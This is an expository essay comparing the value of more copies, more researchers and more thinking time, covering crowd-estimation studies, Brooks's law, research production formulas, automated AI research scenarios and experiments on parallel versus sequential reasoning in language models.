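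A much larger test came from a Dutch casino chain, which ran three competitions in which visitors guessed how many objects were in a giant champagne glass. Many people entered several times. *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) analysed almost 1.2 million of these guesses. Averaging two guesses that a person submitted together reduced the squared error by 16% to 18%, compared with the average squared error of the two guesses. For guesses more than five weeks apart, the reduction was about 30%. However, the players chose when to guess and could talk to each other between guesses.

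Even a very large number of guesses from one person would be worth only about as much as one guess each from two people. The reason is that each person has a personal bias, such as imagining the glass to be deeper than it is, and averaging that person's guesses removes only the random noise around it. Write τ² for the variance of the personal biases and σ² for the variance of the noise. Leaving aside any bias that everybody shares, the expected squared error is

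- τ² + σ²/t for the average of t guesses from one person;
- (τ² + σ²)/T for the average of one guess each from T people.

As t grows, the first of these falls towards τ² but never below it. The average of T people reaches the same error when

$$T = 1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

In the casino data, personal biases had about twice the variance of the noise, which makes T about 1.5. Van Dolder and van den Assem estimate T at 1.9 to 2.5 after allowing for players who improved with practice and for gaps of more than six days between guesses.

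This limits how much copies help, because they share the original's personal bias. If that bias is large and the noise is small, adding one different mind would help more than adding a thousand copies.

The experiments provide less evidence about extra thinking time, because participants did not spend the three weeks between guesses thinking about airports. Waiting seems to help because people forget their first guess and approach the question afresh, which is closer to having a slightly different person answer it than to having the same person think longer. An emulation that worked on a question continuously at double speed would have no such break in which to forget its first guess.

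### Brooks's law

Most work in organisations isn't guessing, and it takes months. Fred Brooks managed the development of OS/360, a very large IBM operating system of the 1960s that was finished late. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he drew from it what became known as Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." He called this an outrageous oversimplification but gave reasons for it.

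New programmers have to learn how the project works, and teaching them takes time from the programmers already working on it. Suppose three programmers have three person-months of work left, so they would finish in one month. Their manager adds two more people, and one of the original three spends the month training them. The other two complete two person-months of work in that time. The team of five then does the remaining person-month in 0.2 months, so the project takes 1.2 months instead of one.

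If nine person-months of work had remained, the same decision would have helped. The original three people would have needed three months. With the newcomers, the team would have completed two person-months of work in the first month and the remaining seven in another 1.4 months, finishing in 2.4. But somebody also has to divide the work again, and five people need more meetings than three. If these tasks take another three person-months, the team saves no time.

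Some jobs can't be divided among workers. Brooks's example was pregnancy, which takes nine months however many women are assigned to it. In software, programmers often have to find and fix one fault before they can see the next.

The third problem is communication. A team of n people has n(n−1)/2 pairs who might need to talk, which makes 45 pairs for ten people and 190 for twenty. Doubling the team therefore roughly quadruples the number of pairs. If each pair needed half an hour a week, each person would spend four and a half hours a week talking in the team of ten, and nine and a half in the team of twenty. This is the worst case, because most programmers in a well-organised project never need to talk to most of the others.

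Researchers have found exceptions to the law. In 1989 Tarek Abdel-Hamid simulated software projects on a computer and found that adding people to a late project always made it more expensive but did not always make it later. As in the example with nine person-months left, newcomers can save more time than their training takes if enough work remains.

Researchers disagree about whether developers of open-source software, which volunteers often write together over the internet, are each more productive in larger teams. Didier Sornette and colleagues reported in 2014 that doubling the number of active developers typically multiplied a project's output by about 2.5. In 2016, Ingo Scholtes and colleagues studied 58 projects with more than 30,000 developers in total and found instead that output per developer fell as teams grew.

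Some of this disagreement could come from how researchers measure output, because neither the number nor the size of changes to a program measures how useful they are. Cause and effect are also hard to separate. An exciting new release may attract more developers and give each of them more to do, which would make large teams look unusually productive. Neither study tested Brooks's claim, which was about adding people to a late project.

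Emulations would avoid only the training delay in Brooks's law, because a copy of a programmer on the project would already know the work.

### When a group can beat its best member

A group gains most from its members when a right answer is easy to recognise. In the letters-to-numbers problem, one student could show the others why a sum would work, so the whole group could use the idea. If nobody can prove who is right, the best member may lose the argument to somebody more confident. Even on a problem with a clear answer, a group that only recognises its best member's solution does no better than that member would alone.

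To solve a problem that none of them could solve alone, the members of a group must know or notice different things, like the people in Lorge and Solomon's model who could each solve one stage. Even then, they may fail, because groups tend to talk about what everybody already knows. In experiments on this tendency, researchers give each member some facts that the others don't have, so the group can identify the best option only by combining them. Li Lu and colleagues reviewed 65 such studies in 2012, covering 3,189 groups. Groups with scattered facts were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups in which everyone had all the facts.

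The other members' knowledge must also be worth the time it takes to communicate. Three students working on a code can explain a sum in a few seconds, whereas a new programmer may need weeks to understand a project. Writing things down can reduce this time, and so can dividing the work so that few people depend on each other.

Two new copies of one emulation would understand each other's shorthand and habits of thought, but at first neither would know anything the other didn't.

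## Research with more scientists or with more years

Two copies of a scientist who know the same things could still work on different questions. How much this speeds up a field depends partly on whether they can answer the questions in any order. Many discoveries have to wait for earlier ones, as jet engines and transistors did.

Suppose a field needs ten discoveries in a fixed order. Each year, every researcher attempts the next discovery, with a one in five chance of success. When anyone succeeds, everyone moves on to the one after it. With n researchers, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is 1 − 0.8<sup>n</sup>, so the ten discoveries take an average of 10/(1 − 0.8<sup>n</sup>) years.

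| Researchers | Years at ordinary speed | Years at double speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 25 |
| 2 | 27.8 | 13.9 |
| 10 | 11.2 | 5.6 |
| 20 | 10.1 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 5.0 |

A second researcher nearly halves the time, because most attempts fail and two people can make them simultaneously. Going from ten researchers to twenty saves only about a year. No number of researchers can finish in under ten years, but doubling everyone's speed always halves the time. The example favors large groups, because it assumes that no two people make the same attempt.

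### Why more scientists seem to add so little

Yudkowsky thinks real science is close to the bottom of this table. He writes that "an extra decade seems much more valuable than adding warm bodies". His evidence is that the world doesn't seem to have changed much more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, although the number of scientists had grown vastly. He admits that he knows most of the fields only from a distance, and nobody has agreed on a unit for adding up their progress.

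One of several explanations he considers is that problems are getting harder and each field hires just enough people to keep progress steady. He finds this plausible for a company like Intel, which plans its products years ahead, but doubts it could hold for science as a whole, where fields take whatever money they can get and nobody coordinates the total.

Or scientific work may be hard to divide among more people. If the most important discoveries build on one another and the best people are already working on the next ones, additional scientists have little to do. If either explanation is right, AI systems that spread onto more computers would gain no more from their numbers than human scientists do.

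Yudkowsky favours a third explanation, that people are bad at organising science. The physicist Max Planck claimed that new theories win only when their opponents die, and hiring more scientists does not speed that up. Yudkowsky also wonders why a startup with ten people often seems as innovative as a corporation with ten thousand. He suggests that an organisation has room for only a few "heroes", and that others stop trying once those places are full. He concedes that this mechanism isn't very convincing and that the sociology of science isn't his field.

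Copies would escape some of these failings, such as the need for each scientist to spend twenty years in education. But Yudkowsky endorses a test he credits to Hanson, which is to ask why each obstacle that holds people back wouldn't hold back AIs too. Stubbornness and the desire for status would still hold back brain emulations, because they would have the same personalities as the people they came from. A thousand copies of a professor who rejected a new theory would all reject it, and they would not die of old age, so their opposition could last longer than the professor's.

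### The economists' formula

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a formula for research that separates some of these explanations. With L for the number of researchers and A for the stock of knowledge, it is

$$\text{rate of progress} = c \times L^{a} \times A^{b}$$

The constant c sets the overall pace. The exponent a describes how the pace changes when more people work at the same time. If a is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If a is below 1, the speedup is smaller because some of them repeat each other's work or have less useful work to do, which economists call "stepping on toes". The exponent b describes how existing knowledge affects new discoveries. It is above zero if old discoveries mainly help people make new ones, and below zero if the main effect is that only harder discoveries are left.

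If a is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 2<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 1.41. In ten years, the larger group gets as far as the original group would have got in 14. If everyone in the original group works twice as fast instead, and nothing else makes them wait, they get as far in ten years as they would have got in 20. This is true for every value of a and b, because people working twice as fast do 20 years of work in ten.

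| a | Effect of twice as many researchers | Researchers needed to match double speed | Effect of 50 times as many researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 times as many | 50 |
| 0.7 | 1.62 | 2.7 times as many | 15.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 4 times as many | 7.1 |
| 0.3 | 1.23 | 10 times as many | 3.2 |

The formula also answers Yudkowsky's doubt about coordination. If b is below 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, knowledge grows by a smaller percentage each year. If the number of researchers instead grows by n per cent every year, the growth of knowledge settles at about a × n/(1 − b) per cent a year without anyone planning it. When knowledge grows faster than this, problems get harder more quickly than new researchers arrive, and growth slows again.

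### Harder problems or duplicated effort?

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared progress in several fields with the number of people working on it. Chip makers kept doubling the number of components on a chip about every two years, but by the 2010s this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research effort grew by an estimated 4.3% a year on average from 1930 to 2015, which doubles it about every 16 years, yet productivity did not grow any faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) rounds the 4.3% to 4% for its own calculation.

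These figures alone don't show whether a laboratory should prefer more copies or more speed, because they fit different values of a equally well. If a is 1, the 18 times as many chip researchers did 18 times as much useful work, so the problems had become 18 times as hard. Having 18 copies of every researcher would then be as good as making everyone 18 times as fast. If a is 0.5, they did only about 4.2 times as much useful work (the square root of 18), so the problems had become about 4.2 times as hard, and having 18 copies of every researcher would be only as good as making everyone about 4.2 times as fast.

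In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) make the same point in general terms, that steady growth rates determine only the ratio of a to 1 − b. They cite a 2020 review in which Tiago Sequeira and Pedro Neves pooled many estimates of how research output responds to extra effort and found fairly strong diminishing returns, which would put a well below 1.

Individual estimates are shaky, though. Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure of research effort predicts progress significantly better than assuming that a is zero, which would mean that the number of researchers makes no difference. Poor measurement is probably a better explanation than researchers having no effect. For a chess engine, L could be the handful of people working on the best engines or everyone in the world who studies game-playing programs, and the first number can grow much faster than the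 second. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the price of light, but gave up because too many kinds of research, from electric generators to LEDs, had made it cheaper.

Studies of research teams are also inconclusive. *Persistence and Uncertainty in the Academic Career* (2012) found that scientists' output rises less than proportionally with the number of their coauthors, and suggested that large collaborations take a lot of effort to manage. But *Revisiting size effects in higher education research productivity* (2018) found that output rises in proportion to the size of a research group in 106 fields, and more than proportionally in 18.

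The value of a can be low for the whole field even if each group has constant returns. Suppose two groups of ten make the same discovery in the same month and both publish it. Counting papers gives two results from twenty people, but the field has learned only one thing. Copies with the same training would be especially likely to have the same idea in the same month.

### A problem that divided well

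In January 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether a large number of people could solve a hard problem together in public. He started the first Polymath project to find out. In 37 days, 27 people wrote about 800 comments and found a new proof of a difficult result called the density Hales–Jewett theorem.

A later project, Polymath8, had a problem that was easier to divide. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, working alone, had proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 70 million apart. His proof had three parts:

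- an estimate of how evenly the primes spread out;
- a step that turned this estimate into the size of a certain set of numbers;
- a search for the narrowest set of that size.

Volunteers could improve one part without redoing the other two, and everyone could see that an improvement worked because the final number got smaller. Within about two months, they had reduced the number from 70 million to 4,680. James Maynard then found a different method on his own, which brought it down to 600, and the volunteers used his idea to reach 246.

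The group was very good at improving an existing method. It could not have started before Zhang's proof, no matter how many volunteers were available. The next big idea, like Zhang's proof, came from one person working alone.

### Three companies with the same computing power

Most arguments about research change only one thing, such as the number of researchers. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a blog post from 2025, change their number, speed and ability together. They imagine three AI companies with the same total computing power, which they measure in H100s, a type of Nvidia chip:

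| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Median at a leading AI company | The usual mixture | Equal to the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chips multiplied by years | About 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose researchers are AIs that think 50 times as fast as people. It has one calendar year and 10 million chips. To its researchers, the year seems to last 50 years and each chip seems to run at a fiftieth of its normal speed, which is much like having a fiftieth as many chips.

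SlowCorp has as much computing power as NormalCorp, but its staff have only about 15 person-years to decide how to use it, compared with 4,000 at NormalCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp did, so moving from SlowCorp to NormalCorp makes progress at least ten times as fast. The move from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is about as large, so it should also make progress at least ten times as fast. Their best guess is about 20 times.

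The argument is against the view that AI researchers would make little difference because the speed of research depends on experiments rather than ideas. Anyone who holds that view has to accept either that SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp or that making researchers faster and better stops helping at about the human level.

To show how odd the second answer is, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine aliens who have as much computing power as we do, but who think 50 times slower and whose researchers are only as good as our average ones. The aliens could use the same reasoning to conclude that faster researchers would hardly help them, but they would be wrong, because a human company would far outperform theirs. People could be making the same mistake unless they have some special reason to think they are near a limit.

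The estimate of 20 already assumes that bottlenecks remove at least seven-eighths of the potential gain. Greenblatt and Lifland have the staff grow fivefold in the first move and fiftyfold in the second because they expect duplicated effort to get worse as companies grow. This is roughly the same as using 0.7 for a in the first move and 0.3 in the second, since 5<sup>0.7</sup> and 50<sup>0.3</sup> are both a little over 3. By the economists' formula, AutomatedCorp's larger staff would then make progress 3.2 times as fast and its speed would make it 50 times as fast. Together that is 160 times, or eight times the estimate, before counting the researchers' greater ability.

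### Objections to the comparison

Research needs both researchers and experiments, and having too little of either may slow it more than having extra speeds it up. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to growing wheat. A farmer with a hundredth of the usual water gets far less wheat, but one with a hundred times the usual water gets hardly any more, because land then limits the harvest. If a normal AI company already balances staff and chips sensibly, SlowCorp could do much worse than that company without AutomatedCorp doing much better.

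They reply that the balance between staff and chips has never been stable. The computing power available for AI research grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012, when the image-recognition program AlexNet appeared, and 2025. If research worked only within a narrow range of balances, it should have stalled during that growth. Companies also haven't been able to choose the best possible mix, because they can't buy faster employees at any price.

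That reply is weaker if what matters is how many experiments a company can run at close to full scale. The largest AI systems grew with the supply of chips, so this number may have hardly changed. Some ideas work in small AI models but fail in large ones, and some abilities don't appear in small models at all. AutomatedCorp could aim to build smaller systems and run far more experiments at that size, but it would then give up some of the benefit of its chips.

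Nobody has good measurements of how well researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) say that one attempt to estimate this from AI companies' spending was inconclusive. As a cheap alternative, they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both doubled.

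Another objection is that AI companies have adapted to the staff and machines they have. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for every employee and one week to use them. A company suddenly put in this position would waste most of its chips, since its training runs normally take longer than a week. If the whole industry had developed with so few people and so many chips, it would have automated more of its experiments and designed training runs that finished in a day. SlowCorp would then be less far behind NormalCorp, which would weaken the case for a large gain at AutomatedCorp. But AutomatedCorp would also be able to adapt, since it would have 50 subjective years to reorganise its work.

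Greenblatt and Lifland accept that the moves differ in two other ways. First, people need time to get started, so a year of work may be worth more than 52 separate weeks. Greenblatt and Lifland suggest giving SlowCorp two weeks to compensate. Second, a few brilliant researchers may contribute more than everyone else together. AutomatedCorp mainly gains more of these researchers, which may help it less than losing them hurts SlowCorp.

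Greenblatt and Lifland note that AI copies working as researchers could each match the best human and still be worse as a group, because they think too much alike to find the best ideas. For the thought experiment, they also assume that somebody has solved this problem.

### AI researchers in 2026

No company resembles AutomatedCorp, but some now use many AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks largely on their own. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that in August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any given time on the internal platform that the AI company Anthropic uses most. Anthropic said its AI model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude didn't work fully autonomously in any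 area the company measured.

Progress has increased much less than code output. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. In its risk report that August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026).

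Amdahl's formula shows how both statements can be true. If writing code took 40% of a research project's time and now goes eight times as fast, the whole project goes only about 1.5 times as fast. For the project to go twice as fast, coding would have to have taken 57% of the original time. This is a rough comparison, because eight times as much code is not necessarily eight times as much useful programming.

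Duplicated effort could produce a similar result. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has 3,000 researchers and 30,000 agents, each contributing a tenth as much as a researcher. The agents double the company's research staff, and with a = 0.5, progress becomes 1.41 times as fast. We can't tell from Anthropic's estimate which explanation is right, and the estimate is the company's own judgement rather than the result of an experiment.

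Other figures measure how much AI the researchers use. A chart from OpenAI that Willison (2026) reproduced shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from about $50 in April to about $600 in late August. This suggests that researchers find the agents useful, but spending could rise this much whether the company's progress had doubled or increased by a tenth.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tried to measure the results directly by studying a public contest in which programmers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made the training 33 times as fast, an average of about 4% each. METR estimated that people needed roughly 16 hours for each 1% gain, and that they spent most of that time on ideas that failed.

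METR then gave each of six AI models up to $10,000 to improve on a record from March 2026, and they made only small contributions. By METR's uncertain estimate, the same money would have paid for enough human work to gain about 4%. The contest is a hard test for latecomers because people had already found the easy improvements.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI research agents to robots that help pick apples but can reach only the low-hanging fruit. A thousand more robots of the same height would clear the lower branches sooner, but then most would have nothing to do. A taller robot could reach new fruit, just as a more capable agent could contribute something to research that no number of existing agents could.

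### When faster research speeds itself up

If AIs do AI research, progress also improves the researchers. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this would produce "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps getting faster without additional staff or chips. In the economists' formula, this happens if b is above 1, meaning that each 1% increase in knowledge raises the rate of discovery by more than 1%. Studies of industries from farming to semiconductors have found values of b well below 1. But better algorithms also produce more capable AIs that do more research, which adds to the total feedback.

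In their rough calculation, AI training methods have recently become about three times as efficient each year, while the research effort behind them (staff and computing power) has also tripled each year. Tripling the efficiency of the methods raises an AI's score by about seven points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale. If staff and computing power stopped growing, keeping up the pace would require the seven-point improvement in AI to help research as much as tripling both did, which is a gain of roughly 15% per point.

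The best available figure is lower than 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for programmers. In a survey published in April 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, and even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only about 9% per point. At 15% per point, the engineers would have become about nine times as productive.

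The engineers' figure doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's estimate that research was less than twice as fast. If a is 0.5, four times the research effort makes progress twice as fast, so a gain slightly below fourfold would fit both.

Cunningham and colleagues also think the effect per point is growing, because later improvements in AI have helped researchers more than earlier ones. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), called the calculation very loose and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

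An acceleration could also be brief. If AIs can improve only one part of the training process, the other parts soon become the limit, as in Amdahl's law. If two parts each use half the computing power, even a thousandfold improvement in one makes the whole process only about twice as efficient.

Progress can be fast without feeding on itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder, and only this comparison determines whether improvements build on each other. Simply making researchers more productive speeds up progress without changing the comparison. Similarly, running all the scientists in the laboratory at double speed would double c in the economists' formula but leave b unchanged. Progress would be twice as fast, but it would slow down or speed up in the same pattern as at ordinary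 speed.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has described a future in which companies of 100 people could do the work of organisations of 100,000. A thousandfold increase in staff would make research about 32 times as fast if a is 0.5, but about eight times if a is 0.3. Some research would not speed up at all. Anthropic's example is that even an AI able to design its successors would have to wait decades to learn what a drug does over decades of use.

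## Language models given longer reasoning or more attempts

Language models allow a cleaner test than people do because researchers can start exact copies of a model from the same state. The people in the chess crowds and problem-solving groups knew different things, and people given more time get tired or lose interest. A trained model doesn't tire, and it learns nothing from one attempt to the next unless someone shows it the earlier attempt. Researchers can therefore use the same amount of computation for one long chain of written reasoning or for many separate attempts, and compare the answers.

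*Test-time compute* is the computation a trained model uses to answer a question, as distinct from the computation used to train it. Researchers usually count it in tokens, the words and parts of words that a model writes one at a time. Sixteen 1,000-token attempts use roughly as much computation as one 16,000-token attempt.

A longer chain of thought gives a model more steps without making each step faster, so these experiments measure how much the extra reasoning helps, but not the benefit of finishing it sooner.

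Separate attempts save time because a computer can write them simultaneously. Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026), in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, explain why this adds little delay. To write each token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters, the billions of numbers set by training, from memory. Fetching them usually takes longer than the arithmetic, and one fetch can serve many attempts. By their simplified calculation, Nvidia's B200 chip could write about 290 attempts at once before the arithmetic took longer than the fetching. In practice the slowdown came sooner. With a 7-billion-parameter coding model, eight attempts took 1.73 times as long as one, and fifty took 8.9 times as long.

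### Extending the reasoning or starting again

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the program that runs it usually picks one at random according to these probabilities, so two attempts at the same question tend to differ. A researcher can have the model answer a question several times, each time without seeing its other answers, and then combine the answers with an aggregation rule.

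For questions with short answers, the most common answer is usually chosen by vote. Voting doesn't suit computer programs, because two correct programs rarely match word for word. Galanti and colleagues instead ran each program on sample tests and kept the programs that passed. If several passed, they chose the one whose tokens the model had rated most probable on average. If none passed, they chose from all the programs in the same way. They then used separate, hidden tests to check whether the chosen program was right.

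"Sequential" computation can mean several things:

- In trained reasoning, developers have rewarded the model during training for reaching right answers, so it has learned to write out long working, and it ends this working itself.
- In forced reasoning, a program removes the marker with which the model ends its working and puts the word "Wait" in its place, so the model goes on writing.
- In repeated revision, the model receives its earlier attempt and has to answer again, improving on it if it can.

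### Where separate attempts do better

Forcing a model to keep reasoning can make its answers worse. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tested three reasoning models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. On grade-school mathematics, the smallest normally wrote about 385 tokens of working and got 82.2% of the problems right. When the researchers repeatedly inserted "Wait" to make it continue, accuracy rose to 87.3% at about 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at almost 16,000. When they instead used 16,000 tokens for separate attempts, enough for about 40 of normal length, and took a vote, accuracy rose to about 92%.

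Ghosal and colleagues think that "Wait" mainly makes a model's answers more varied. They illustrate this with a simple calculation in which both the answers and the rewards for them follow bell curves. Let d be the distance between the average answer and the best one, and let S be the variance of the answers plus the variance of the reward curve. The average reward is then proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{S}}\; e^{-d^2/(2S)}$$

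which is largest when S = d². If the answers cluster tightly around the wrong place, a little more scatter brings some of them close to the right one, but too much scatter spreads them everywhere. If they already cluster around the right place, any extra scatter hurts. On this account, the early improvement from "Wait" comes from luck rather than better reasoning.

The measurements are consistent with this account but don't prove it. On the grade-school problems, the entropy of the smallest model's answers, a measure of their variety, rose twelvefold as its reasoning grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens. But a model that found a real mistake after "Wait" would also change its answer, which would add variety too. These models had also learned in training to stop when they finished, so the results may reflect the effects of interrupting that habit more than the effects of long reasoning in general.

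*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) found that models did better by starting afresh than by repeatedly revising their answers. It tested several models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no limit on how long they could reason. The models either revised their answer up to seven times or started afresh the same number of times. The result held for both 30 problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition for school students, and 167 programming problems.

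The researchers tested three explanations for the gap. First, the vote might have helped the fresh attempts, but the gap remained when they applied the same rule to the revised answers. It also remained with an ideal rule that always picked a correct answer if there was one. Second, including earlier answers might have hurt the models' performance by making the input longer. To test this, the researchers put up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated computer code in front of each programming problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 62.2% of the problems per attempt without the extra code and 63.2% with it, so the length of the text did not explain the gap.

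Gu and colleagues found clear evidence for the remaining explanation, that models explore less when they can see an earlier answer. The revised programs were more alike than programs written from scratch, and the models wrote far less reasoning for them. On one AIME problem, a model gave 147 as its seventh answer, then repeated almost the same argument and reached 147 again, although the right answer was 735. The chess players who kept looking at squares that mattered for a familiar checkmate got stuck in much the same way.

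However, Gu and colleagues matched the number of answers, not the number of tokens, so part of the advantage of fresh attempts may have come from extra thinking.

### Where longer reasoning does better

Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They gave five openly available models three, six or nine attempts of up to 4,096 tokens each. The attempts were either separate, with a vote at the end, or each one built on the reasoning before it, with a weighted vote among the successive answers. Besides AIME, they used GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With six attempts, the models answered these percentages correctly:

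| Model | AIME 2025, building on earlier attempts | AIME 2025, separate attempts | GPQA, building on earlier attempts | GPQA, separate attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 60.0 | 46.7 | 60.6 | 57.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.0 | 53.3 | 72.7 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 66.7 | 30.0 | 65.7 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 76.7 | 30.0 | 80.3 | 68.2 |
| Kimi-K2 | 63.3 | 43.3 | 74.8 | 73.7 |

Building on earlier attempts did better in 43 of the 45 comparisons, tied in one and did worse in one. Its average lead was about 19 percentage points on the two years of AIME but only 4.5 on GPQA.

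The difference between the two tests could mean that competition mathematics has greater serial depth, or the 4,096-token limit could have caused it. If a problem needs 8,000 tokens, every separate attempt stops halfway, and voting among unfinished attempts helps little. A model that can see its earlier work can continue from where it stopped. Both explanations favour longer reasoning, but the second is not evidence against separate attempts that have room to finish. The results are also noisy, since one AIME problem counts for 3.3 percentage points and the paper's tables differ by up to ten points for some GPT-OSS results.

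Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested models on a simple task that only length could make hard. They gave the models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99, and then named some of the words. The models had to look up the numbers for those words and add them up, which required no knowledge or planning.

None of the models tested, including two with more than 600 billion parameters, could reliably handle more than six words at once without writing out their working. With trained reasoning, GPT-5 got the total right at least 80% of the time for up to 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 for up to 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro for up to 120.

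Sinha and colleagues compared written reasoning with voting in a version of the task where the words arrived two at a time. A Gemma model with 12 billion parameters either wrote out its reasoning or gave many direct answers, with the final answer chosen by vote. Both methods used about the same number of tokens. Voting did only slightly better than a single direct answer and much worse than written reasoning.

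### Small errors in long tasks

Long tasks are hard even for a reliable worker. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result, it completes 100 steps with probability 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, it completes them about 90% of the time. More generally, if p is the reliability of each step, the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to one half is

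$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

This gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show on a test of single steps, lets a model manage tasks ten times as long.

Extra computation can raise p, the reliability of each step, if the model uses it to check its work. If checking catches and repairs half of the mistakes, a reliability of 99% per step effectively becomes 99.5%, and the model completes 100 steps about 61% of the time.

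Separate attempts can also help, but how much depends heavily on whether votes are taken after each step or only at the end. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time. Only about one complete attempt in 23,000 succeeds, so a vote among a hundred finished attempts is almost useless. But if the model tries each step three times and keeps the majority answer before moving on, and its mistakes are independent, each step is right 99.97% of the time. The whole task then succeeds about 74% of the time.

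The Gemma result shows how easily that calculation can fail. Voting among the model's attempts at every turn barely helped, probably because copies of one model tend to get the same sums wrong.

An error at one step can also make errors at later steps more likely. When Sinha and colleagues put wrong totals into the record of a model's earlier answers, the model made more mistakes in later turns, and larger models were no less susceptible. But models trained to reason stayed about as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong, perhaps because they worked out each turn without referring back to those answers.

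More recent models can complete much longer tasks. METR measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, in the hours a skilled person would need. This was about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, which is near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. If each minute of human work were one step and any error made the task fail, the error rate would have fallen from about one in 300 steps to less than one in 1,300. This is only an illustration, since the models can correct some of their mistakes. The increase in task length also reflects better training and tools, so we can't credit it to longer reasoning alone.

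### Problems that more processors cannot shorten

Some tasks that look serial can be done in parallel. One person adding 1,024 numbers needs 1,023 additions in a row. With 512 people, each can add one pair, then half of them can add the resulting sums in pairs, and so on, until the total is ready after ten rounds.

Computer scientists put problems like this in a class called NC. A problem of size n is in NC if it can be solved by a number of processors that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, in a number of rounds that grows no faster than a fixed power of the logarithm of n. The class P contains every problem that a single processor can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Every problem in NC is also in P.

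Most computer scientists believe that some problems in P are not in NC, which would make them inherently serial, but nobody has proved it. One likely example is computing the output of a large circuit of logic gates, where each gate may have to wait for another's result. A fast parallel method for this problem would lead to a fast parallel method for every problem in P.

The theory applies directly to the transformer, the design behind almost all large language models. A transformer has a fixed number of layers that run one after another, though each layer does a great deal of work in parallel. A longer question gives each layer more work but doesn't add layers, so the model can carry out only a fixed number of sequential steps before it writes its next token. This limit is stricter than NC's, which lets the number of rounds grow slowly with the size of the problem.

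A language model can do more steps in sequence by writing out its working, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. A model that writes 1,000 tokens runs through all its layers 1,000 times in sequence. In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that an idealised transformer can solve exactly the problems in P, those solvable in polynomial time, if the length of its working can grow polynomially with the length of the question. Generating 1,000 separate one-token answers also takes 1,000 passes through the layers, but these run in parallel, and taking a vote among the answers adds only one more step in sequence.

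Sinha and colleagues point out that a transformer could in theory add a whole list within its fixed number of layers, so the addition task is a poor example of an inherently serial problem. The models they tested had just not learned to do this. They therefore repeated the test with a chain of 2×2 matrices to multiply. They note that most experts believe a fixed number of layers cannot do this for chains of every length. Without written working, the models could not multiply even two matrices, so we can learn little from this result about long chains. This problem isn't inherently serial in the strict sense either, because processors can multiply a chain of matrices in pairs, just as they can add numbers in pairs.

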